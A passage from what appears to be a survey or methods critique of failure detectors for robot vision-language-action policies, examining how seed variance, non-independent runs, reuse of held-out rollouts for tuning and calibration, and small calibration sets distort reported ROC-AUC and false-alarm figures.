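|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 1.2 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 2.3 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| SAFE-MLP | 2.9 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| STAC | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

STAC shows the difference between repeating a run and changing the tasks most clearly. It needs no training, so it gives the same unseen rollouts the same scores in every run, and its result hardly changes unless the tasks do. VLA-TuG scores 47.0 ± 0.6 on new signatures, but the 0.6 doesn't measure how much the score would change on a different set of signatures.

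In their 40 real-robot runs, Podolinsky and colleagues held out each of eight tasks five times. If all 40 runs were independent, VLA-TuG's 5.8-point lead over random alarms would have a standard error of 1.8 points. If the five runs for each task were near-duplicates, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

Seligmann and colleagues ran each method with a single seed on LIBERO-Plus and expected little variation because there were so many rollouts. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary sampling noise, but less so for LLMD, whose results on the real kitchen task depended heavily on which noise sample they fixed.

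The best remedy for a small benchmark is to try every split, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with all 20 splits of their six tasks. But these splits overlap heavily, so they aren't 20 independent experiments, and the results still cover only six tasks.

### Rollouts with more than one job

Gu and colleagues kept some rollouts of the seen tasks out of training, then used those same rollouts to choose each detector's settings, report its score on seen tasks and calibrate its threshold.

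The first two uses together inflate the seen-task score. For π0 on LIBERO, the search covered 135 combinations of settings for each version of SAFE. Each split had 140 seen-task rollouts for evaluation, of which about 21 would be failures at π0's overall failure rate. With so few failures, the measured score of a detector whose true ROC-AUC is 73.5% would vary by about 6.6 points from one sample to another. Picking the best of 135 combinations on such a sample could easily raise the score by a few points through chance alone.

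This luck doesn't raise the unseen-task score, because the held-out tasks played no part in the choice. The reuse therefore makes the drop on new tasks look larger than it is. It can't explain much of the drop on the Franka arm, where Gu and colleagues tried only 12 combinations for each version and had equal numbers of successes and failures.

The third use could raise the false-alarm rate above its target even without a change of task. The settings were chosen because they separated these particular successes from these particular failures, so the calibration successes may score slightly lower than new successes from the same tasks. The threshold would then be slightly too low. This effect is probably small compared with that of training on the calibration tasks.

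In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues calibrate the progress probe's threshold on successful demonstrations rather than on the policy's own rollouts. If the policy moves less smoothly than the demonstrations, its successful rollouts will fall behind schedule more often and cause extra false alarms. The threshold affects their average detection times but not their ROC-AUC scores.

Podolinsky and colleagues avoid reusing rollouts by splitting those from seen tasks four ways, with 65% for training, 15% for choosing settings and checkpoints, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing. But the real robot succeeded in only 145 of its 399 rollouts, so this split left just 12 to 14 successes for calibration.
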